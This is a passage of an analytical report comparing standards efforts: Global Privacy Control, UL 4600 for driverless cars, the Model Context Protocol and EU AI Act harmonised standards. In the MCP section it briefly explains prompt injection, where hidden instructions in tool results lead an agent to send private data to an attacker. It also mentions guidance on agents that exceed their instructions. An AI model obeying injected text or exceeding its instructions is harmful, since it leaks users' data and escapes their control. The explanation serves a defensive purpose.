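In *WG New Spec* (W3C, 2026), W3C's technical reviewers discussed how Global Privacy Control (GPC) differed from Do Not Track (DNT), and one said that GPC was directly attached to a law. The reviewers were "satisfied, but with concerns" that a design built around American laws and without room for extensions might spread less easily elsewhere.

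### Enforcement and compliance

In August 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in the first public enforcement action under California's privacy act. According to Jenner & Block's *California Attorney General Sends “Strong Message” in Fining Sephora $1.2 Million* (2022), the Attorney General alleged that Sephora had not disclosed that it sold personal information, had not honoured requests sent through signals such as GPC, and had not fixed these problems within the 30 days allowed. He also sent notices to other businesses that he said were failing to process such signals.

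However, few browsers could send GPC. TrueVault's *New CA Law Mandates Support for Opt-Out Signals* reports that when California passed the law in 2025, Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo had built-in support, but Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had roughly 90% of the market, did not. DNT had the opposite problem, since websites ignored it even though the major browsers sent it.

The 2025 law, the Opt Me Out Act, requires every browser to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. The setting must be "configurable by a consumer" and easy for a reasonable person to find, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). The legislature so left the choice with the user, as advertisers had wanted for DNT. Browser makers that comply with the law are not liable if websites break the rules.

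Eleven states now require businesses to honour opt-out signals (Pringle, 2026, *Show Me That You've Opted Me Out*). In August 2026, GPC's editors told W3C's reviewers that more than 385,000 websites declared support. They also cited Amazon's report of about 349.5 million advertising opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with GPC switched on. The signal is therefore in wide use, but these figures do not measure how many sites obey it, because a site can declare support without obeying the signal and Amazon counted requests received.

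Enforcement records are less favourable, though regulators pick cases where they suspect a breach. In November 2026, California fined Hertz $1.55 million for ignoring GPC and making it harder to opt out on its car rental sites, according to Legal 500's *Hertz Pays $1.55 Million For Ignoring Opt-Out Signals* (2026). Earlier that month, CalPrivacy voted to advance rules that would require sites to check for a signal before loading advertising trackers. The agency said that many businesses still failed to detect or honour signals, according to Legal 500's *California Proposes CCPA Regulation Updates* (2026). Some failures may be technical. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Proposes Amendments to Strengthen Opt-Out Preference Signal Compliance* (2026) quotes the trade group TechNet as saying that smaller businesses often depend on outside suppliers and can struggle to process signals even when they intend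 to comply.

### What legal duty explains

DNT and GPC are technically almost the same, so better engineering is unlikely to explain why GPC got further. The law changed the consequences of refusal. An advertiser that ignored DNT could continue as before, but a business that ignores GPC in California risks a fine and an order to change its systems. The industry's consent also mattered less, because walking out of W3C would not remove the legal duty. That duty did not produce reliable compliance by itself, as the Hertz case shows four years after Sephora.

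The comparison cannot isolate the effect of legal duty, because GPC also differed from DNT in several other ways. GPC is narrower: it targets the sale and sharing of data, whereas the June draft of DNT would have restricted much of what third parties could collect. GPC also came later, when many websites already had consent tools that could be set up to read a signal.

The privacy act penalised refusal and settled what the signal meant, a question on which the DNT group had spent years. A law that only required companies to honour "Do Not Track" might have moved the argument over the word "tracking" into the courts. Because legislators and regulators had already done the hardest part of the drafting, GPC is weak evidence that a small group of drafters does better than a large committee.

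## UL 4600: a driverless-car safety standard that began with one author's draft

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for assessing the safety of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting, and a draft existed before there was a committee to vote on it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published the standard in April 2020. The standard lets each developer define "safe" but requires them to defend the definition, which avoided an argument like the one over the meaning of "tracking" in Do Not Track.

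### Standards for cars with drivers

Two international standards already covered much of the electronics in cars. ISO 26262, from 2011, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448, released in preliminary form in January 2019, deals with cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because snow hides a road sign. Both assumed a human driver, according to FOURIN's *米国、世界初のレベル 4 自律走行車の安全規格* (2020), an article in a Japanese trade monthly.

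That assumption fails at the upper levels of the scale engineers use for automated driving. At Level 3, the car drives itself but may ask a person to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over, provided the car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which the developer designed it. The software must then handle faults that a driver could once have corrected.

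Driverless cars also use machine learning to recognise people and objects. Engineers can check a brake controller against a specification, but they cannot fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A month later, Mike Wagner spoke at a UL event about the state of the industry. He ran Edge Case Research, a safety company that Koopman had co-founded. Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, then began talking to him about a new standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

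### An argument instead of a test

UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition comes from a British defence standard. A safety case consists of claims about what the vehicle does safely, arguments for believing them, and evidence such as test results. UL 4600 lists the topics the case must cover, including maintenance and what happens after a crash. It doesn't specify which sensors to use or how many miles to drive before launch.

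Each clause of the standard sets a requirement, then lists "prompt elements", which are hazards, examples and known mistakes to consider. Prince explained the four grades of prompt in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast interview *UL 4600*. A developer must always address a mandatory prompt, and must address a required one unless it can explain why the prompt does not apply, for instance because the system uses no AI. Many of the examples fall into the other two grades and are only highly recommended or recommended.

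FOURIN gives a small example of a safety case. A developer claims that its car does not hit pedestrians. It argues that the car detects every type of pedestrian and then stops or steers around them, and that the developer has identified the situations where detection is difficult and reduced the risk in each. The evidence consists of test results, an analysis of which types of pedestrian the tests covered, and data on how reliability improved during development.

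Under the standard, a developer who claims that the car perceives its surroundings well enough must also report at least how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021).

Those figures can still mislead. Prince recalled a system that was more than 90% accurate on test data but missed everyone wearing yellow, the colour that road workers wear in Pennsylvania. She gave it as an example of what the lists of pitfalls are meant to catch. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a test wear yellow, and the system misses only those 20. It would detect 98% of pedestrians but none of the road workers. To fix the safety case, the developer would have to break down its results by clothing, retrain the system and test it again, or keep the car away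 from roadworks.

Developers choose safety performance indicators to check whether the assumptions in the safety case hold on real roads after launch, as Fratrik and Nneji (2020) of Edge Case explained in a presentation. If the car meets more cyclists than expected, for example, the developer may have to revise the safety case as well as the software.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same form of requirement, in which developers would use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to deploy in a particular way.

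### Thirteen months from draft to standard

UL had a draft by March 2019, while it was still forming the panel that would revise the draft, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Wired Features Work to Create UL 4600, the Standard for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). The panel's members therefore started from a text that was already based on the safety case.

A panel of 31 experts approved the standard. By October 2020, the panel had representatives from 32 organisations, and FOURIN listed 22 of them that had agreed to disclosure or that UL could name.

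| Type of member | Members named by FOURIN |
|---|---|
| Developers of automated driving | Argo AI, Aurora, Azevtec, Uber |
| Carmaker | Nissan |
| Chip makers, other suppliers and software firms | Ansys, Infineon, Intel, NXP, Renesas, Veoneer |
| Insurer | AXA XL |
| Research organisations | Beijing Research Institute of Automation for Machinery Industry, Edge Case Research, KATECH, Mitre, Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
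| Universities | Nanyang, Waterloo, York |
| Government | Pennsylvania and US transport departments |

The panel also included Liberty Mutual (another insurer) and the Center for Auto Safety (a consumer group). Those without a vote could register as stakeholders and comment on the text, and 190 organisations had done so by October 2020.

UL released a review draft in October 2019, and stakeholders sent hundreds of comments. The panel had a voting version by 13 December. Almost all of that version went into the first edition unchanged, according to the note accompanying Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019). Any major revisions therefore came before the vote. Participants also supplied some of the material in the hazard lists, so the published text was not Koopman's alone. He calls himself a principal contributor in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL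 4600 safety standard*, which he last updated in 2021.

Koopman had some stake in the standard, though he had no driving system of his own to promote. Edge Case told developers in a presentation that they needed products to collect evidence for a safety case, and a standard built around safety cases could help the company find customers.

UL published a second edition in March 2022 and a third in March 2023. The third added driverless trucks and more detail on emergencies, such as the danger to responders when part of a crashed vehicle is still powered. A task group that included emergency responders worked on these changes. The panel also raised or lowered the grade of some prompts as members learned more about the risks. The safety case remained the basis of the standard.

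### Who took part and who uses it

Uber's self-driving unit was among the first to join the panel. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, said the company had a lot to contribute because it had already been working on the problem. In July 2019, while the panel was revising UL 4600, Uber published its own safety case framework for anyone to use. Aurora also published a framework, which Prince said contained the main elements of UL 4600 without claiming to follow it. Aurora's *Out on the road* says more generally that industry standards inform the framework.

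Waymo, which now leads the US market for paid robotaxi rides, was not on the panel when Prince gave her interview, shortly before the third edition. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company described UL 4600 as a "suggested standard". Its absence from the panel doesn't show whether its engineers use the standard. Of the developers that did take part, Argo AI has since closed and Uber has sold its self-driving unit to Aurora.

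Nobody can count the companies that conform to UL 4600, because they don't have to announce it and receive no certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". So a developer could join the panel, vote for the standard and never tell the public whether it met the requirements. The support of Uber, Aurora and Argo AI is therefore weak evidence that developers would accept a safety standard with binding limits.

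SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of automation, agreed in June 2020 to apply parts of UL 4600 in its own standards. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still treats UL 4600 as the source of the overall safety case, into which a developer fits its work under the two ISO standards.

### Intel's model and IEEE 2846

Intel had a vote on UL 4600, but it also had its own safety model. Its subsidiary Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, had published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. Intel (2019) promoted RSS as a technology-neutral starting point for the industry and recommended a separate layer of fixed rules to check the decisions of a car's AI.

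One RSS rule sets a minimum following distance. In simplified form, if two cars travel at the same speed *v*, the distance is vt + v²/2r − v²/2f, where *t* is the rear car's reaction time, *r* is its minimum braking rate, and *f* is the front car's maximum braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, *r* of 4 metres per second squared and *f* of 8, the safe distance is 20 + 50 − 25, or 45 metres. If the developer makes the more optimistic assumption that the front car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the distance falls by a third, to 30 metres.

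Intel offered RSS to a working group of the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, and Intel's Jack Weast chaired the group. The group planned to produce a formal mathematical model of safe decisions and a method for testing whether a vehicle conformed to it, according to TelecomTV's *IEEE to define a formal model for safe automated vehicle decision-making*. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, was narrower. It sets out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for developers to consider in their safety models, according to IEEE Spectrum. In the example above, it would cover the assumption about the front car's braking but not the formula. A developer could conform to the standard using RSS, a competitor's model or its own.

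About 30 organisations took part and each had one vote, according to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*. They included Waymo, Ford and Nvidia. Nvidia, a competitor of Intel, was leading a separate group on how to assess automated vehicles, according to Axios' *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars* (2019).

The project may have narrowed because Intel's competitors had an obvious reason not to make its model the industry's standard. But a complete model of safe driving is also harder to agree on than a list of assumptions, whoever writes it. Koopman's draft had an advantage on both counts, since he was not selling a driving system and the text did not prescribe how such a system should behave.

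### Objections and replies

The 2020 survey *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* criticises UL 4600 for providing no benchmarks for road tests and no criteria for safety or performance. According to Underwriters Laboratories' own *Intent and key principles*, the standard sets neither a pass mark nor an acceptable level of risk. Two developers could therefore both conform while accepting very different numbers of crashes.

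Prince replied that the technologies and operating conditions varied too much for a common test. She doubted that the panel would have finished a conventional standard even in five years. Koopman argued that developers were free to choose their design but not how they justified it. For example, the standard strongly recommends that they add up the risks from all hazards, since many small risks can together make a vehicle dangerous. But in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he co-wrote, he acknowledges that the approach leaves developers room to decide what "safe" means. The replies explain why UL could not write a pass mark in 2019, but they don't offer a way to compare different companies' cars.

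The document's length also put people off. The first edition ran to 281 pages, with hazards ranging from lightning strikes to black tyre treads on fresh asphalt. Koopman said developers only had to do "the stuff that matters", and they can reuse work they have done for the ISO standards. That helps, but deciding which items matter is a large task, and developers still have to explain why each required item they leave out does not apply.

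Some people thought it was too early for any standard and feared that UL would lock in outdated technology. Koopman answered that UL 4600 requires no particular technology and that UL can revise it whenever necessary. Two new editions came out within three years, which supports his second point.

His defence of the assessment rules is less convincing. The approach behind the initial draft called for external assessment, partly for transparency. The published standard requires a self-audit and an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the developer. Prince said independence meant keeping the assessment away from people such as the head of the engineering department that built the system. Koopman encouraged companies to hire an outside firm and pointed out that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and traceable. But an employee who finds a gap may still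 have to delay their employer's launch, and the public has no right to see the safety case or the report.

### What regulators have done

US transport officials helped to develop UL 4600, but their current plans are for a different kind of requirement. In July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it would define how it expected driverless cars to behave and devise tests to measure this. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle met the requirements, according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. A safety case cannot offer that certainty, because its acceptance depends on an assessor's judgement.

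Britain's draft safety principles also start from behaviour. They require automated vehicles to match a careful and competent human driver, and they describe observable conduct without setting numerical targets. The industry group techUK supported both choices in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

The United Nations rules that countries adopted in June 2026 are closer to UL 4600 in one respect, because they cover how a manufacturer manages safety as well as how its vehicles perform. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the rules require audits of safety governance and continued monitoring, and take effect in January 2027.

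China showed the most direct interest in UL 4600. In June 2023, Prince said that China was adopting it as a national standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023). China's industry ministry announced a mandatory standard in August 2026. Under that standard, outside certification bodies will test vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation from July 2027, according to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*. Developers selling in China will therefore need an outside body's approval, which UL 4600 has never required.

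## Agent protocols: connection standards that AI companies wrote themselves

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a compatibility standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps by using other software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published MCP as its own design in November 2024, and by December 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it. Intel, by contrast, offered its driving-safety model to a committee that included competitors, and the resulting standard left the model out.

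### Why agents need a common connection

A language model produces text. It can write that a meeting should move to Thursday, but another program has to change the calendar. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) pointed out that before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection. To connect ten AI applications to 50 services, developers may have to write 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, they need 60 implementations, one for each application and each service.

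In MCP, a server is a program that offers access to a service, and a client is the part of the AI application that communicates with it. The current specification illustrates an exchange with a weather service, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

1. The client sends the server a request called "tools/list".
2. The server returns a list of its tools. One entry has the name "get_weather", a short description, and a rule that each call must include a location.
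3. The model reads the list and, when a user asks about the weather in New York, selects this tool.
4. The client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and the location "New York".
5. The server returns a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies, and the client passes it to the model, which can use it in its answer.

The model never contacts the server directly, so the application can prompt the user for approval before step 4. The server can also request more information. For example, if the user must confirm the deletion of three files, the server returns a confirmation question instead of a result, and the client repeats the original request with the user's answer attached. The exchange works the same way regardless of which company's model selected the tool.

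### From one company's project to a shared foundation

Anthropic first designed MCP to let a single application, such as its Claude desktop program, exchange messages with a server on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The makers of the programming tools Cody and Zed announced support at launch. OpenAI added MCP to its software kit for building agents in March 2025, and Google said in April that its Gemini models would support it.

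The same month, Google published its own protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a file, called an agent card, that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the task's progress without knowing how the first agent works inside. For example, a company's travel agent could use MCP to check an employee's calendar and A2A to ask an airline's agent to change a flight. Because the two protocols do different jobs, Google could promote A2A without opposing MCP.

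Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) when the Linux Foundation set it up on 9 December 2025. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. A2A was not among these founding projects.

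The eight founding platinum members were Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Platinum membership cost $350,000, according to Willison (2025) in *Agentic AI Foundation*. The foundation later announced 97 new members.

MCP's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month by July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Automated systems can download the same kit many times, so this figure does not show how many people or companies use MCP. But the main competing products support MCP, which is good evidence that it has become the usual way to connect agents to tools.

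### Who can change the specification

The project introduced formal procedures in July 2025, eight months after publication. Anyone can submit a Specification Enhancement Proposal and develop it with a sponsor from among the maintainers (Model Context Protocol project, 2025). A group called the Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals.

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, the two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the rules, though two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the Linux Foundation's project company must approve. In December 2026, the Lead Maintainers were David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP, and Den Delimarsky. Both came to the role from Anthropic. The six Core Maintainers included Nick Cooper of OpenAI and Clare Liguori of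 AWS, whose appointment the Model Context Protocol project (2026) had announced in April.

Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says this is partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". Foundation members therefore cannot buy a vote on the specification, but one employer's staff can still hold both of the most powerful positions. The transfer to the foundation thus changed MCP's legal home more than who controls the text. A2A, by contrast, joined the Linux Foundation with a steering committee of company representatives.

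Anthropic's competitors have still been able to change MCP substantially. Until 2026, a client using a remote server first had to open a session. The server could issue a session number, and later requests carrying that number had to reach the same machine or one that shared its records. This was awkward for cloud companies, which spread traffic over many machines. The July 2026 version removed sessions, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it.

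Google says it "led the charge" for this change because it needed MCP to handle millions of simultaneous queries on its cloud service. That is Google's own account, but the change clearly suited large cloud providers. It also broke compatibility with existing software, so the Model Context Protocol project (2026) gave developers ten weeks to test the new text before its release. Anthropic's first draft settled the basic pattern of listing and calling tools, but the original connection design changed once large users found it impractical.

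The project also now requires a matching test in its test suite before a proposal to change the standard can become final. It must wait at least 12 months between marking a feature for removal and removing it.

### Why competitors accepted Anthropic's draft

A larger pool of compatible tools was probably the main attraction. Developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers by December 2025. If OpenAI or Google had promoted a competing protocol, it would have had to persuade many of those developers to redo their work. Each time another AI company adopted MCP, the existing servers also became useful to more customers, which gave developers a reason to build more.

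MCP was also easy to adopt. The specification was open, so a competitor could use it without negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic had published software kits and sample servers with it, so engineers could try the protocol before their company committed to it. A company could support MCP while keeping its own ways of connecting tools.

MCP also required companies to reveal very little. A server receives the name of a tool and the information needed to use it, but not the model's internal parameters, training data or safety test results. A company could therefore adopt the protocol without exposing its most valuable secrets or accepting limits on which models it released. This is one reason companies might not adopt safety standards as willingly.

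The companies' public explanations fit this account. In the press release announcing the foundation, Google said that new technology needs shared standards to be widely adopted, and Cloudflare said that open protocols free developers from the fear of being locked in to one supplier. A press release is weak evidence of private motives, but each company had an obvious commercial interest in the result, which is enough to explain its support.

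Neutral ownership seems to have mattered less at first. ChatGPT and Gemini supported MCP before Anthropic gave it away, so their adoption cannot have depended on the transfer. The change in ownership may have reassured companies planning to invest more. AWS said a vendor-neutral home would let developers "invest confidently" in the protocol.

### Security requirements arrived after the first release

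The first version of MCP had no common way for a client to prove that it had permission to use a remote server. This was less urgent while the server ran on the user's own computer, but Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted at launch that Anthropic's specification described connections to remote servers as the next step.

The March 2025 version added an authorisation framework based on OAuth, an existing internet standard that lets a person give an application access to an account without handing over the password. A June 2025 revision required clients to name the server they wanted access to. This makes it harder for a malicious server to take the digital token it receives and use it somewhere else.

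The July 2026 version included six more authorisation changes. One defends against mix-up attacks. An MCP client may connect to many servers and deal with several login services. When a user approves access, the legitimate login service issues a temporary code. In a mix-up attack, a malicious login service tricks the client into sending it that code, which the attacker can then try to use. To prevent this, the login service puts its name in the response so that the client can compare it with the name it recorded at the start.

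Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to make this comparison when the name is present, but only recommends that login services include it. A response with no name can still get through. The project plans to tell clients in a later version to reject such responses. Outside companies run many of the login services, and an immediate requirement could have cut off their users.

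The MCP specification also recommends human approval without requiring it. It says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications should ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. But an ordinary tool call does not show the server whether anyone approved it, so an application can exchange valid MCP messages while letting its agent delete files without approval.

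In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or the result of a tool call. If the model obeys, it may send private data to the attacker using access that the user legitimately granted. Better login checks would not solve this problem, because OAuth can establish that the agent has permission to read the data, but not that the user wanted it sent.

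MCP's history suggests that when adoption drives a standard, the people writing it first solve the problems that stop others from using it. Authorisation became one of those problems as companies moved from local programs to remote services. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) said developers spent most of their integration time on it. Early adoption helped by showing the maintainers what needed fixing, but it also meant they had to fix it in a system already in use, whereas the TLS 1.3 working group had sought security analysis before deployment. The MCP maintainers made this easier by borrowing OAuth, which others had already tested, instead of inventing their own method.

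### The US government's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards and testing, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, almost 15 months after Anthropic published MCP. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity. The plan leaves companies and open-source developers to write the protocols. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the agency's contribution includes finding gaps and producing voluntary guidelines.

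CAISI had already asked the public about agent security in January. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counted more than 80 substantive replies. NIST's own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reported wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. They chose to reply, so they may not represent companies in general, but their answers suggest a commercial demand for better security.

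The most detailed work on identity has come from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. In a February 2026 paper, the centre suggested building agent identity on existing standards, including OAuth, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. The paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October the centre published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

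Many organisations let agents use a person's login details, so the records cannot show whether the person or the agent took an action. Under the principles, each agent would instead have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access would be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw. It would also leave a record that it could not alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide, and will pass what it learns to standards bodies.

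CAISI appears to have a new name. A September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published the next month by NIST, NSA and CISA, calls NIST's centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The document gives developers voluntary advice on handling agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. Like the identity principles, it is government guidance, and a developer could follow both and still need MCP to connect an agent to its tools.

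## The EU AI Act's harmonised standards: a large committee and a missed deadline

Anthropic wrote the first version of MCP by itself, and other companies were free to ignore it. The European Union instead left the technical detail of its AI Act's rules on high-risk AI to a committee of several hundred experts. The first deadline was April 2025, but the first standard didn't come out until July 2026, the same month that a postponement of the high-risk rules took effect.

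### What the Commission asked for

In May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, in a request known as M/593. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the Commission, the request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking that a system meets the law. In 2025, after the Act had become law, the Commission issued an amended version, M/613.

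The Act leaves some hard questions to these standards. For example, it requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. Two academics in Paris observed that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, according to *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Earlier standards dealt with product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. A laboratory can test that, but there is no comparable test for how much bias in a hiring tool is too much.

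The standards cover high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. They do not cover frontier models as such, because general-purpose models have separate obligations and a voluntary Code of Practice. The standards matter for a frontier model when a company builds it into a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants.

### Why companies take part

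A provider (the company that puts a system on the market) can comply with the Act without using the standards, but following one gives it a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities have to prove that its system breaks the requirements the standard covers. A standard gains this status only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Without a standard, the provider has to work out its own way of showing compliance, which the regulator may not accept.

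Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and writes about AI standards, says that nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body until harmonised cybersecurity standards arrived in 2025. The standards let them assess their own products instead. Most providers of high-risk AI can assess their own systems with or without such standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, so they mainly gain legal certainty.

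Companies also have a reason to help write the text, because it will determine the easiest way to comply. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy can submit it. The closer the standard comes to that policy, the less the company has to change.

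### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one and found 143 people who appeared to be involved.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

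More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, but most of those companies had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four, and Amazon had two.

Corporate Europe Observatory found most of these people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21. It acknowledged that the list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every claim of membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a reason to advertise their role, so the count may overstate their share, though the group saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentioned the committee online.

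The European Commission has given two different answers about whether industry supplies most of the participants. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still did. A year later, it told the European Ombudsman that a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that outsiders cannot open.

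Part of the disagreement may be about how to classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted them with corporations to reach its headline figure of 55%. Counting them as independents instead would put 62% of its sample outside industry. Neither count measures influence. An officer on one national AI committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five did the writing.

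### Barriers for small organisations

As in ISO, experts join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, and a multinational can pay to join several of them. One expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to express very similar opinions, who turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but a delegation head who also works on that committee can influence that position.

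EU law gives four organisations, representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, the right to take part but not to vote. Their staff have to follow several working groups at once. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) said collecting members' feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job. Someone at another non-profit said it had taken nine months to get access to documents. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer organisation ANEC €1.37 million to work on standards on every subject, not just AI.

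These groups have some influence. The small-business organisation runs the working group responsible for three of the main standards, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness, whose public *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) had reached its eleventh edition by November 2025. Sebastian Hallensleben, then JTC 21's chair, accepted that large corporations usually had more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits did everything they could. The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

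### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory also complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025.

The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no record of the experts' employers, since the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It argued that a 2024 court ruling in favour of public access to harmonised standards did not extend to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected applying to the committee the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no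 conflict of interest. That requirement would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

That is a good argument against copying the conflict-of-interest rule, but it does not explain why the public cannot know who employs the experts, because publishing a list would exclude nobody. In a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, said that the Commission had clarified how it supervised the work but that important questions about transparency remained. She added that the court had not decided whether the public interest also required access to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November, she asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

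### A dispute over the starting text

Some JTC 21 participants wanted to use an existing international management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the push came from the United States and large technology companies. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

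A company that sells AI in many countries would save money if one standard worked everywhere. But Hallensleben said that ISO/IEC 42001 covered an organisation and its processes, while the Act covered products. "Risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 also means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified applicants, then under the first meaning its maker could weigh the chance of a lawsuit against the profit from selling the tool. Under the second, it has to deal with the harm to the applicants.

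The Commission ruled that the international standard was unsuitable for this purpose. JTC 21 agreed to go through the subject line by line, following international standards except where the Act required something else. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The companies had considerable influence over the discussion because they had an existing text and its editor took part, but their text was not adopted.

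### The deadline slips

The original request set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat. Press reports usually gave August 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

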